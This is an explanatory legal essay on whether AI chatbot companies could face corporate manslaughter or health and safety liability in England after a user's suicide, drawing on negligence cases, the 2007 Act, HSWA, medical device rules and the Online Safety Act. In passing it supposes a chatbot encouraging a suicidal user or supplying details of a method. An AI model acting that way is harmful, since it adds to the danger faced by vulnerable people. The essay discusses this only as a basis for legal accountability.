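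Under *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), courts judge defendants by what was known at the time of the accident. Two men were left permanently paralysed after spinal anaesthetics on the same day in 1947. The hospital had stored the anaesthetic in glass ampoules kept in disinfectant, which was thought to have seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors did not generally know of this danger in 1947, so the Court of Appeal held that the anaesthetist had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." A hospital that kept storing ampoules this way after the danger became known would not have had that excuse.

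The best-known case on an industry that lags behind is the American decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather warnings that might have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, although the sets were cheap and reliable. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway. He wrote that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

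The decision does not bind English judges, and Hand was more willing than Mustill to blame a company for doing what everyone else did. Their positions are closer than they look, because *Stokes* does not protect a practice that common sense shows to be clearly bad. Hand's precaution was also easy to judge, because everyone knew what a radio did. The effect of a new safeguard on a suicidal user may be hard to establish, even for the engineers who built it.

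### How lawyers expect the cases to apply to AI

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how English courts would probably deal with harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, and the Taskforce, which is backed by the Ministry of Justice, published it in 2026. The statement is not law and does not deal with crime, but judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out.

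The Taskforce sees no need for a new theory of negligence. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, a court would consider what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have done, looking at industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested its model. The expected standard would change with the technology and common practice.

Most of the detail in the summary concerns professionals who use AI. They are likely to be negligent if they do not check that a system suits the task, or if nobody oversees its output. The summary has much less on how carefully a developer must test a general-purpose model before releasing it. A&O Shearman suggests that the extensive safeguards at most established model providers may show that they met the standard. That is possible, but a company with many safeguards could still have lacked the one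 that mattered.

Software updates raise a problem similar to the one in *Baker*. The Taskforce thinks that an application developer which sends out updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman calls this somewhat surprising, since it could discourage companies from fixing their products. The firm answers that failing to update could itself be a breach, and would make harm more likely.

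Academic work has concentrated on harms to which several companies contribute. Negligence law may struggle to attribute responsibility for these, so *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), published in *Law, Innovation and Technology*, offers a systems theory of foreseeability and reasonable care across the "AI value chain". The 2007 Act raises a similar difficulty because it ties the standard to the particular organisation. A jury would have to decide which tests to expect of a general model's developer and which to expect of a company that builds an app on the model.

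### Can a company fall far below a standard that nobody has set?

An AI company's barrister would probably argue that jurors cannot decide whether conduct fell "far below" the expected standard unless they know what that standard is. The judges in *Thompson* and *Baker* had an official booklet and an official limit to work with, and even they were reluctant to make one employer go further than the rest. If nobody has published a limit for chatbots, the barrister would say, jurors would have to invent one after the death, using the hindsight that Denning warned against.

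Prosecutors would reply that negligence law has never needed a code. *Stokes* requires a company to weigh the danger against the cost of preventing it, and it can do that without official help. Hand later expressed the same exercise as a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. (This assumes that the precaution would prevent the harm entirely. If it would only reduce the probability, *P* is the reduction.) English judges do not usually calculate in this way, but the formula shows how a danger and an available precaution can create a standard where no guidance exists.

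Hand's formula also helps to separate a narrow failure from a gross one. Suppose a safeguard would prevent harm valued at £1.1 million, taking into account both its probability and its seriousness. If the safeguard costs £1 million, leaving it out is negligent under the formula, but a slightly lower estimate of the risk would reverse the answer. If it costs £10,000, the harm is 110 times the cost, and the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the result. No English court has used such a ratio to define a gross breach, but a large margin would let jurors be sure that the company should have acted even if they could not settle the exact figures.

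The company's argument is stronger in a criminal court, though it is never a complete defence. In *Baker*, Lord Kerr thought that employers could no longer treat the Code as a lasting standard after 1976, while the trial judge let average employers rely on it until the late 1980s. If experienced judges can read the same evidence and reach dates more than ten years apart, a jury could hardly be sure that an average employer who followed the Code in 1982 had fallen *far* below what could reasonably be expected. Even Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had only been slow to act on a risk still tolerated under the official guidance, which might be negligent but does not look gross.

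*Stokes* comes closer to a gross breach. GKN's doctor knew that the oil could kill and had already killed someone, and a proper warning would have cost very little. A jury might still have seen this as a mistaken medical judgement about a rare disease, but the company could not have claimed that it had no standard to follow, because the danger and the remedy were both apparent.

The prosecution's argument is therefore strongest where a company knew of a serious danger, could have taken a cheap precaution that would probably have worked, and had no good reason for not taking it. It is weaker where the risk or the precaution's effectiveness was uncertain. A civil court can decide that a safeguard would probably have helped, but in a criminal trial the prosecution would have to make jurors sure that the company should have adopted it on the evidence available at the time. Early research on a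 new safeguard may not be enough.

### What an expert may tell the jury

Few jurors know how a careful company tests a language model. The CPS expects expert evidence to be critical in many corporate manslaughter cases. It distinguishes experts on the activity that led to the death from experts on how the organisation managed safety and supervised its staff. The second group can include HSE staff or independent safety consultants.

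An expert can explain what the standard required and how far the defendant fell short of it, but the jury decides whether the shortfall was gross. The leading authority is *R v Sellu* (2016). David Sellu, a bowel surgeon, had been convicted of gross negligence manslaughter after a patient with a perforated bowel died of the resulting infection. The prosecution said he had been far too slow to investigate and operate. One of its experts repeatedly told the jury that particular failures were grossly negligent, and the judge repeated six of these opinions in his summing-up.

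The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. English law sometimes lets an expert give an opinion on the point the jury must decide. A psychiatrist, for example, can say whether a mental condition substantially impaired a defendant's self-control, because that is a medical matter. But "gross" is not a medical term. The court said experts could place a surgeon's negligence on a spectrum and give examples, but jurors had to make the final judgement on all the facts as they found them.

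The experts' language alone was not enough to overturn the verdict. The court's main concern was that the trial judge had not explained what separates gross negligence from serious mistakes, so jurors may simply have adopted the experts' label. While deliberating, the jurors had asked whether they were "deliberating legalities" or judging "as human beings, lay people", and the judge had answered by repeating his earlier directions.

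The CPS applies *Sellu* to companies too. Its guidance asks experts for examples and yardsticks, and warns that they cannot take over the jury's function by simply asserting that a failing was gross. An AI expert could help jurors by saying that a missing test would have taken two engineers a day, that four comparable developers ran it before every release, and that new staff learn about it in their first month. If the expert then added that the company had fallen "far below" the standard, the judge would need to remind the jurors that this was their decision.

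### The trial of Dr Cornish and the Maidstone trust

Frances Cappuccini gave birth by caesarean section at Pembury Hospital in Kent on the morning of 9 October 2012. She bled heavily afterwards, and surgeons operated again under general anaesthetic. At about 12:20 the anaesthetist, Dr Nadeem Azeez, removed her breathing tube, but she did not start breathing properly on her own. He gave her oxygen with a bag and face mask.

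Dr Errol Cornish, a locum consultant who was looking after another patient in the theatre next door, came to help at about 13:00. He examined her, made a call that brought a more senior anaesthetist, and left by about 13:40. Doctors did not get a tube back into her airway until about 14:15. Her heart stopped an hour later and she died at 16:20.

Prosecutors charged Cornish with gross negligence manslaughter and Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust, which ran the hospital, with corporate manslaughter. They would have charged Azeez as well, but he had gone to Pakistan. The trust was the first public body charged under the 2007 Act and the largest organisation prosecuted up to then, according to CMS's *No case to answer against Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust*.

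After the prosecution finished its evidence, both defendants asked Mr Justice Coulson to stop the trial. He applied the test from *R v Galbraith* (1981). A judge must stop a case if there is no evidence that the defendant committed the crime, or if the evidence, taken at its highest, is so weak that a properly directed jury could not properly convict on it. If the strength of the evidence depends on whether a witness is reliable, the judge should normally leave the case to the jury.

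*R v Cornish and Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust* (Inner London Crown Court, 2016) shows how a prosecution can fail for lack of a benchmark. The prosecution argued that Cornish should have put the tube back immediately. Everyone accepted that a bag and mask was a proper way to ventilate a patient, and the judge had expected to hear how long a doctor could safely go on using one. The prosecution produced no guidance on that, and its expert, Professor Hopkins, did not address it. The only written guidance in evidence was the trust's own, under which doctors in doubt should take the tube out and use a bag and mask or a similar device.

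Hopkins had called the failure to replace the tube basic and fundamental. In cross-examination, he accepted that Cornish could reasonably have taken 15 minutes to assess the patient. He also accepted that it could have been reasonable to call a consultant instead, which Cornish more or less did. The alarms had been silent and the patient's oxygen levels were good. Coulson found no proper evidence of negligence, let alone gross negligence, and thought the facts could hardly have been further from gross negligence manslaughter.

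The prosecution made three criticisms of the trust:

- **Appointments.** It said that the trust should not have appointed Azeez, who needed the equivalent of three years' training in the UK. He had worked as an anaesthetist in Lahore for six and a half years. Hopkins did not know exactly what that work involved, so he could not say whether it was enough. The prosecution also criticised the trust for having no record of a final interview with Cornish, but he had worked there twice before.
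- **Appraisal.** The trust had appraised Azeez three times in two years. Hopkins's main complaint was that the appraiser had taken his word for the hours of extra training he had done, which his contract did not require in the first place. A month before the death he had attended a course that covered this very emergency.
- **Supervision on the day.** Nobody could say clearly who was supervising Azeez. The rota appeared to name one consultant, who denied it and said that by custom the supervisor was Cornish.

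Only the last of these gave the jury any evidence of a breach. Coulson held that this breach could not be gross without evidence that the confusion had caused a real problem, for instance by making Azeez delay a call for help. In fact, three more senior anaesthetists had come to assist him. There was also no evidence that the confusion had contributed to the death. On 28 January 2016, the jury acquitted both defendants on the judge's direction (Dyer, 2016, *First case of corporate manslaughter against NHS trust collapses*).

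The case failed because the evidence did not show a serious fault in the way the trust was run. Other issues in the case do not explain the collapse. The judge rejected the trust's argument that the prosecution had not properly identified the senior managers responsible. He also disagreed with the prosecution's belief that it had to prove manslaughter by one of the doctors before it could convict the trust. He noted that Parliament had expected most cases to involve a breach of health and safety law or guidance, and nobody alleged one here, but he did not treat that as enough to defeat the case.

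The judge distinguished throughout between one-off errors and failures of the system. A mistaken decision about one doctor's qualifications was not a failure in how the trust managed its activities. An AI company could argue the same about one engineer's mistake, but it would struggle to do so about a decision on how to test a model that millions of people use, because that decision is part of how the company manages the activity.

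Coulson also heard that some NHS trusts at the time did not appraise their doctors regularly, or at all. He did not suggest that this would have excused the Maidstone trust if it had done the same, and he said that such a systemic failure might well have been a breach. The prosecution lost the case badly, but the judge still did not assume that a widespread practice was acceptable.

The trust's own guideline was the only written standard before the jury and helped the defence, which is more encouraging for AI companies. A developer might hope to use its internal rules in the same way where no official guidance exists. But every witness who discussed the guideline agreed with it, and a developer's rules would carry much less weight if independent experts thought them reckless.

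### Who could give evidence about AI safety

Nobody has yet given this kind of evidence about an AI company in a corporate manslaughter trial. A case about a chatbot would probably need more than one kind of expert. Someone who builds or tests language models could explain which safeguards were available. A psychiatrist or suicide prevention specialist could explain what the user's messages revealed about the danger. A safety management consultant could say, without knowing much about AI, whether the company had a workable system for reading complaints and stopping a release.

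The people who know most about testing at the leading developers are likely to have worked for or with them. They may own shares in one, depend on it for research access, or have signed a confidentiality agreement. Some critics of the industry will also have commitments, such as a public campaign for stricter regulation. Experts in criminal cases owe a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the side paying them, and the party calling an expert must disclose anything that might reasonably cast doubt on the expert's impartiality. A past job at a rival company would not normally bar a witness, but the other side could question them about it.

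In *Baker*, the trial judge relied on consulting engineers who described what they had advised employers to do about noise in the 1970s and 1980s. The UK Supreme Court noted that nobody had suggested they worked for or advised any of the defendants in those years. They were also less exposed to hindsight than an expert who formed a view after the claim began, because they were describing advice they had given at the time. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be an independent tester who had advised other developers shortly before the death and kept the reports.

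Disagreement between experts will usually help the defence. The prosecution has to make the jury sure, so the company may need only one credible expert whose opinion withstands logical analysis, as *Bolitho* requires. Prosecutors would do better to build their case on precautions that even opposing experts accept, such as investigating repeated reports of harm.

An expert must also support an opinion with evidence. In the Maidstone trial, Hopkins theorised that poor ventilation could have led to the cardiac arrest even after doctors had replaced the tube. He could cite no paper that established this, only experiments on rats and dogs from the 1950s and 1960s, and the judge thought the theory too speculative to leave to a jury. A judge could reach the same view of an AI expert who relied on a few laboratory tests of a different model, especially if the company had changed its chatbot since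 the death and nobody could repeat the conversation.

The CPS says that expert evidence is not mandatory to prove the breach where the issues are already clear. For example, if a company's engineers had written before launch that a safeguard was failing and that a particular fix would take a week, jurors could understand the problem without much help.

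## Health and safety law and official guidance, and how far they reach AI

Jurors' task is easier when Parliament and a regulator have already addressed the danger that killed someone. The first conviction under the 2007 Act, that of Cotswold Geotechnical, was in such a case.

### The pit at Stroud

On 5 September 2008, Alex Wright, a 27-year-old geologist, was examining soil in a deep pit on a development plot in Stroud. His firm's only director, Peter Eaton, told him to finish up and left for the day. According to The Construction Index's *Civils firm is first to be found guilty of corporate manslaughter* (2011), the plot's two owners heard a shout about 15 minutes later and found Wright buried up to his head. One of them climbed in and cleared enough soil for him to breathe, but more earth fell and covered him completely.

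Industry guidance was that firms should keep people out of excavations more than 1.2 metres deep. SHP's *First corporate manslaughter conviction delivers £385,000 penalty* gives the depth of Wright's pit as 3.5 metres, nearly three times that limit. The firm's junior staff typically worked in unsupported pits between 2 and 3.5 metres deep, so this was not an isolated lapse.

The firm admitted that its system of work was deficient and that it had given no specific training on trial pits. According to Cedrec's *Firm appeals corporate manslaughter charge*, it argued that the guidance and British Standards were less prescriptive than the prosecution claimed, that others in the industry worked in similar ways, and that Wright had broken company policy by entering the pit. The jury convicted on 15 February 2011, after 90 minutes according to Nield's *Geotechnical firm guilty*. An AI company could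 make similar arguments about loose guidance and common practice, and the prosecution would have no figure like 1.2 metres to rebut them.

Two days later the judge fined the firm £385,000, payable at £38,500 a year for ten years. Bastable, a defence solicitor, calculates in The Construction Index's *First conviction for corporate manslaughter* (2011) that this was 115% of turnover in the year of the accident. SHP's *Corporate manslaughter appeal rebuffed* (2011) reports that the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that May, though it accepted that the fine would put the firm out of business. Roper confirms that the firm went into liquidation.

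### What counts as health and safety legislation

Section 25 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* defines health and safety legislation as "any statutory provision dealing with health and safety matters". Its examples are HSWA, the equivalent Northern Ireland order, and the health and safety provisions in Part 3 of the Energy Act 2013, which deals with nuclear regulation. Regulations made under an Act also count.

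The words "including in particular" introduce the examples, so other laws can qualify. But the 2007 Act does not define "health and safety matters". The phrase could mean only the law on workplaces and dangerous industries that bodies such as HSE enforce, or it could mean any provision that aims to protect people's lives or health. The wider reading is probably better, because the definition does not mention work and the offence protects customers and the public as well as employees.

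The Energy Act example covers only the provisions of Part 3 that deal with health and safety, which suggests that a court should look at individual provisions rather than whole statutes. A law with several purposes may therefore contain some health and safety legislation, which will matter for the OSA.

If a provision qualifies and relates to the alleged breach, section 8(2) gives the jury three questions. In the Cotswold case, they could have answered them like this:

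1. **Did the company fail to comply?** Section 2(1) of HSWA requires employers to ensure their employees' safety so far as is reasonably practicable. The firm let staff work in unsupported pits, although it could have supported the walls or kept people out.
2. **How serious was the failure?** The practice was routine, the pits were far deeper than the guidance allowed, and HSE had already warned the firm.
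3. **How much of a risk of death did it pose?** The risk was severe, because collapsing soil can bury someone faster than a rescuer can dig them out.

A failure to comply with health and safety law is not always serious. The CPS cites *R v British Steel* (1995), in which the court held that a company cannot escape liability by showing that its senior managers took steps to ensure safety if staff at the operating level did not take all reasonably practicable steps. A jury might find such a failure minor.

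The burden of proof also differs. On charges under HSWA or regulations made under it, section 40 requires the defendant to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The 2007 Act does not extend this rule to corporate manslaughter, so the prosecution should have to prove its whole case on that charge.

Cotswold originally faced both charges. SHP reports that the judge asked whether the two burdens might confuse the jury, and the prosecution then dropped the HSWA charge. Section 8(2) still required jurors to consider whether the firm had complied with HSWA. The CPS still says that it will often be appropriate for prosecutors to bring both charges, so a judge in an AI case might have to explain the difference between the burdens.

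### Official guidance and approved codes

Under section 8(5), health and safety guidance must be a code, guidance, manual or similar publication about health and safety matters, and it must come from an authority that enforces some health and safety legislation.

HSE's published guidance on excavations meets both conditions. A British Standard may be about safety, but the British Standards Institution does not enforce the law. An HSE inspector's warning to a single firm comes from the right authority but is hard to call a publication. So even in the Cotswold case, some of the best evidence of the expected standard probably fell under the catch-all in section 8(4).

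The explanatory notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* say that the jury does not have to consider guidance because it is not an authoritative statement of the required standard. They also suggest that guidance helps jurors judge how serious a breach of health and safety duties was. Section 8(3)(b) is worded more widely, since the guidance must relate to "the alleged breach", meaning the breach of the duty of care. A jury can therefore consider guidance even if the company broke no health and safety legislation.

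HSE's approved codes of practice carry more weight than its ordinary guidance. HSE can approve a code under section 16 of HSWA with the consent of the responsible minister. Failing to follow a code is not an offence in itself. But under section 17, if a company is charged with breaching the duty that the code explains, and the prosecution proves that the company did not follow a relevant part, the court must treat the breach as proved on that point unless the company shows that it met the duty in another way.

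HSE has an approved code on controlling legionella bacteria in water systems, for example. The operator of a cooling tower can depart from the code but, if prosecuted under HSWA, would have to show that its own method also met the law. That rule, in section 17, does not apply to a corporate manslaughter charge, where an approved code is guidance that the jury may consider or ignore.

HSE has no approved code on chatbots, but its general guidance might still be relevant. *Leading health and safety at work*, which HSE publishes jointly with the Institute of Directors, tells boards in every sector to monitor how well their safety arrangements work and to review them after incidents. The prosecution could put this guidance to a jury if directors had never asked about deaths linked to their product. The company would reply that the guidance concerns duties under HSWA, and that it owed no such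 duties to someone using a chatbot at home.

### Does section 3 of HSWA cover a chatbot used at home?

Under section 3(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, every employer must conduct "his undertaking" so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, people it does not employ "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". The duty extends beyond workplaces, and the CPS says it can protect customers and members of the public. Northumbria University records that prosecutors charged Prince's Sporting Club, a boating company, under this section after an 11-year-old customer died. They left the charge on file after the company admitted corporate manslaughter.

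An **undertaking** is, broadly, a business. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), a contractor's employee was burned while repairing a tank at a chemical plant. The House of Lords upheld the plant owner's conviction, holding that the repair was part of the owner's undertaking even though a contractor was doing it. Whether an activity is part of an undertaking depends on the facts.

*R v Mara* (1987) is closer to the supply of a product. A cleaning company left its machines at a supermarket and let the shop's staff use them, one of whom died from an electric shock caused by a damaged cable. The Court of Appeal held that the company was conducting its undertaking by making the machines available, although none of its own workers was there.

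A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has more control than the cleaning company had, because it operates the system throughout every conversation and can change it quickly. The argument is weaker against a developer that lets people download a model and run it themselves, because that developer may have no control over how they use it.

The company could rely on section 6 of HSWA in reply. That section requires designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers to make articles "for use at work" safe, so far as is reasonably practicable, and to carry out the necessary testing. Parliament later extended it to fairground equipment, including its use to entertain the public. The company would argue that Parliament had little need to add fairground equipment if section 3 already covered every product that a business supplied to the public.

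That argument is good for a ladder or a toaster, which leaves the maker's control when a customer buys it, but less convincing for a hosted chatbot, which the company continues to operate. The wording of section 3 therefore favours the prosecution, but no appeal court has applied it to a chatbot's replies to someone at home. A judge might reasonably decide that Parliament did not mean a workplace safety law to go that far.

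**Exposed to risks.** The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum's cooling system contained legionella bacteria, and the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger to passers-by was enough. But in *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords said that HSWA was not concerned with trivial risks. The same year, in *R v Porter*, the Court of Appeal quashed a headteacher's conviction over a small boy who had jumped from some playground steps. It said that the risk had to be real rather than fanciful or hypothetical, and that ordinary life involves some risks.

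A chatbot company would not necessarily be protected by the argument that a suicidal user was already at risk before the conversation began. The jury convicted the NHS trust under HSWA even though the patient at Goodmayes Hospital took her own life. But a hospital takes charge of its patients, while a chatbot company usually never meets its users. The prosecution would have a stronger case if the chatbot had encouraged the user or supplied details of a method, because it would then have added to the danger.

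*R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011) dealt with two appeals, one about a worker crushed in a sweet-making machine and the other about a litter-picker hit by a car. The Court of Appeal accepted that the foreseeability of danger is relevant to whether a risk exists and to which precautions were reasonably practicable. But the prosecution did not have to show that the company could have foreseen exactly how the accident happened.

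For a chatbot, the prosecution would therefore need to show that the company could have foreseen a danger to people in crisis, but not that it could have predicted a particular conversation. Foreseeability has become easier to show since families began suing over such deaths. A company might still argue that the danger was not foreseeable when it launched an early version.

A court decides what was reasonably practicable by weighing the risk against the cost and difficulty of removing it. The CPS notes that a company may have a defence where the risk is small and the measures needed are great. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), however, courts have required a company to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which is a stricter test than Learned Hand's formula.

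On an HSWA charge, section 40 would require the company to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A developer that had never tested how its chatbot responded to suicidal users would struggle to prove this, because it could not say how large the risk was or how much a safeguard would have reduced it. On the manslaughter charge the company would have nothing to prove, but jurors could still count the lack of testing against it.

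If section 3 applies, so does the more specific duty in regulation 3 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which requires every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks that its undertaking creates for people outside its employment. Jurors could struggle to decide whether a safeguard was reasonably practicable, but they could easily see whether a company had assessed the risk to its users at all.

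### Providers based overseas

Many of the largest chatbot providers are American, but HSWA mainly governs activities in Great Britain. Ministers have extended it by order to some activities elsewhere, such as offshore oil and gas work. The 2007 Act has a rule that covers foreign companies, but HSWA does not. A court could therefore have jurisdiction over the manslaughter charge but find that section 3 did not apply to the company.

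Courts presume that Parliament does not intend to regulate conduct abroad unless it makes that clear. A provider could argue that it conducts its undertaking in California, where its staff build and test the model. The prosecution would answer that the provider also conducts it in Britain, by offering the service to people here and exposing them to the risk in their homes. Neither argument is settled, because the leading cases on section 3 concern businesses operating in Britain.

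A London office would not necessarily solve the problem. The CPS warns prosecutors to identify the right company within a group. The subsidiary that employs the London staff might only sell subscriptions, while the parent company that runs the chatbot might employ nobody in Britain.

### HSE's position on AI

HSE said in its 2024 regulatory approach to AI that existing health and safety law applies when AI affects safety at work, and that employers should assess the risks of using it and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also oversees the safety of machinery and other products supplied for use at work, which would include an AI system that controls a crane.

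The 2024 approach gives no advice on how to test a chatbot before releasing it to the public. Consumer products are mainly the responsibility of the government's Office for Product Safety and Standards and local trading standards officers.

Section 3 means the same whatever HSE's priorities are. Under section 8(2), the jury considers whether the company complied with the law, even if no inspector would have taken up the case. But HSE's focus on workplaces affects the evidence. If no inspector visits chatbot developers, they will not have received the kind of warning that Cotswold did, and HSE has little reason to publish detailed guidance for them. A prosecutor who persuaded the judge that section 3 applied would still have to show what it required in practice.

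### Product safety law

The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 prohibit producers from placing unsafe consumer products on the market. On the wide reading of section 25, they are health and safety legislation, because they deal directly with risks to health and safety. It is much less certain that a chatbot is a "product", because the regulations do not expressly include software supplied on its own and were written with physical goods in mind.

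The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make new product safety regulations, but it defines a product as a "tangible item". Ministers could therefore use it to regulate a talking teddy bear that contains an AI model, but not the same model when a child reaches it through a website, even if the model gave the same dangerous answer in both cases.

If the child died after using the teddy bear, the jury would have to consider product safety law under section 8(2), assuming the wide reading of section 25 is right. The jury might have no product safety law to consider if the child had used the website instead, but this difference has nothing to do with how carefully either company behaved.

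### Therapy chatbots and medical device law

Medical device law is a better candidate because it expressly covers software. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, whether something is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer intends, as shown by its labelling, instructions and advertising. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would probably qualify, but a general assistant probably would not, even if many people used it to talk about their depression.

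The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the regulations in practice, published guidance in 2025 on which digital mental health products count as devices. Device manufacturers must have evidence that their products are safe and perform as intended. Since June 2025 they have had more detailed duties in Great Britain to monitor products in use and report serious incidents.

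These rules have a good claim to be health and safety legislation, since their main purpose is to protect patients. If they are, the MHRA is an authority that enforces such legislation, and its guidance on device safety meets both conditions in section 8(5). The maker of a therapy chatbot, like a construction firm, would then have statutory duties and official guidance on how to meet them.

The jury would still have to consider how the failure related to the death. A company that forgot to register a thoroughly tested chatbot with the MHRA has broken the rules, but in a way that posed little risk to anyone. Claiming to treat suicidal patients with no evidence that the chatbot is safe for them is a far more serious failure.

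A developer can often stay outside the medical device regulations by making no medical claims. A disclaimer may not be enough if its advertising promises treatment, but a company that consistently sells its chatbot as a general assistant has a good argument that the regulations do not apply. If the company knows that thousands of users treat the chatbot as a therapist, that knowledge could raise the standard of care expected of it in negligence, even though it does not make the chatbot a medical device.

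### If no health and safety legislation applies

A general chatbot used at home may fall outside all of these laws. If so, the jury would still have to consider section 8(2), but it would find no failure to comply. It would therefore not reach the other two questions in that subsection, or section 8(3)(a) on attitudes and practices.

That alone would not give the company a defence. Section 1(4)(b) defines a gross breach without mentioning health and safety legislation, and the lack of a breach of that legislation was not why the Maidstone prosecution failed. The judge in an AI case should also make sure jurors do not give the company credit for complying with rules that never applied to it.

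Under section 8(4), jurors could still consider how great the risk of death was, what the company knew about it and which precautions were available. They could also consider a British Standard or a foreign regulator's guidance if it was relevant, but the prosecution would have to persuade them that a careful company would have followed it. In the Cotswold case, by contrast, the prosecution could begin with a legal duty that plainly applied to the firm.

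## Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 (OSA) comes closer than HSWA to covering the conversations people have with chatbots at home. It requires social media platforms, search engines and some other internet services to protect users from illegal content and children from some lawful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties and issues codes of practice (the Ofcom codes) that recommend ways of meeting them.

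Prosecutors could use an Ofcom code in a corporate manslaughter trial in two ways. They could argue that it is health and safety guidance under section 8 of the 2007 Act, or rely on section 50 of the OSA, which governs the use of the codes in legal proceedings generally.

### Is the OSA health and safety legislation?

The argument under section 8 depends on whether the OSA is legislation "dealing with health and safety matters". If it is, the jury must consider any relevant breach of it. Ofcom would also be an authority that enforces health and safety legislation, so the jury could treat its codes as health and safety guidance. No court appears to have decided this question.

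The prosecution would start with the OSA's purpose, which section 1 describes as making internet services safer for people in the UK. Section 234 defines harm as physical or psychological harm. The duties also resemble workplace safety law. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a provider must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content, then manage the risks of harm it identifies. The 1999 management regulations also use the phrase "suitable and sufficient". Under section 41 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), Ofcom must consult people with relevant expertise in public health, science or medicine when it prepares a code.

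The company would answer that the OSA regulates communications. The duties that deal with suicide also deal with fraud, terrorism and intimate images, and other parts of the OSA protect journalism and political debate. The examples in section 25 of the 2007 Act are all laws about workplaces or dangerous industries. Parliament added one of them, Part 3 of the Energy Act 2013, years after the 2007 Act came into force, and it could have added the OSA in the same way. The company could also rely on the principle that courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

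The argument from the Energy Act is weak because the examples in section 25 are not a complete list and Parliament had no need to add to them. The principle about doubt does not help the company much either, because treating the OSA as health and safety legislation would not make any new conduct criminal. The prosecution would still have to prove a gross breach.

The objection about fraud and terrorism is harder to answer, because section 10 of the OSA, the main duty on user-to-user services, covers every kind of illegal content. A court could answer it by looking at how the duty applied to the death. A company that failed to protect users from content encouraging suicide has failed to manage a risk to life, even if the same section also required it to act against investment scams. That is probably the better reading, but prosecutors would be unwise to rest a case on it.

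If the court accepted this argument, the jury would have to consider the company's breach of the OSA under section 8(2), and could look at any attitudes or practices that had encouraged the breach. It would not matter that Ofcom punishes a breach of these duties with a civil fine rather than a prosecution, because section 8(2) requires only a failure to comply.

### Codes as evidence under section 50

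Section 50 of the OSA makes Ofcom's codes admissible in legal proceedings, whether or not the OSA is health and safety legislation. When a court or tribunal decides a question, it must take into account any provision of a code that appears relevant and was in force at the time the question relates to.

In a manslaughter trial, however, the jury decides whether the breach was gross, and section 50 does not mention juries. On a narrow reading, only the judge has to take the code into account, for example when deciding whether the company owed a duty of care or whether the evidence is strong enough to go to the jury. On a wider reading, the jury is part of the court when it decides a question of fact, so the judge must direct jurors to take the relevant provisions into account.

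The way courts handle the police codes of practice supports the wider reading. Section 67(11) of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 uses very similar words to require courts to take those codes into account. In *R v Forbes* (2000), the police had failed to hold an identity parade that their code required. The House of Lords said that in such cases the judge should explain the breach to the jury and invite them to consider its possible effect. A judge in a chatbot case could likewise decide which provisions of an Ofcom code were relevant, explain them, and let the jury decide how much weight to give them.

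This would be odd, because jurors would have to consider a relevant Ofcom code but may ignore HSE's guidance under section 8(3), even one of its approved codes. However, section 50 covers only Ofcom's codes, not its guidance on subjects such as how to assess risk. Jurors could consider that guidance under section 8(3) if the OSA is health and safety legislation, and otherwise only under the catch-all in section 8(4).

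The date of the breach could be decisive. According to Ofcom, the illegal content duties took effect on 17 March 2025 and the duties protecting children on 25 July 2025. If a company released an unsafe chatbot in January 2025 and a user died that February, section 50 would not require anyone to consider a code that came into force in March. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct it at any time. If it left the same fault in place until someone died in 2026, the jury would be judging conduct that continued while the code was in force.

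Jurors could still hear about a draft code as evidence of what the company knew. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) sets out proposals from June 2025, including automated tools to detect illegal suicide content. The proposals are not binding, but a large provider could hardly claim afterwards that nobody had thought of such a tool. The trial judge in *Baker* used a consultation paper similarly.

### Does following a code protect the company?

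Under section 50(1), a provider does not become liable merely by departing from a code. Section 49 allows alternative measures, as long as the provider pays particular regard to users' privacy and freedom of expression. Unlike section 17 of HSWA, which applies to approved codes, the OSA does not shift the burden of proof to the company. In a manslaughter trial, the prosecution would have to prove both that the company departed from the code and that its alternative was inadequate.

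Section 49(1) of the OSA treats a provider as complying with a duty if it takes the measures that Ofcom's code recommends for that duty. Even if the OSA is health and safety legislation, jurors would then have no breach of that duty to consider under section 8(2) of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007.

Section 49 covers the duties in sections 10 and 12, on illegal content and the protection of children, but not the duties to assess risk in sections 9 and 11. A company could therefore adopt every measure in a code and still break the OSA because it never properly considered how its service might contribute to a suicide.

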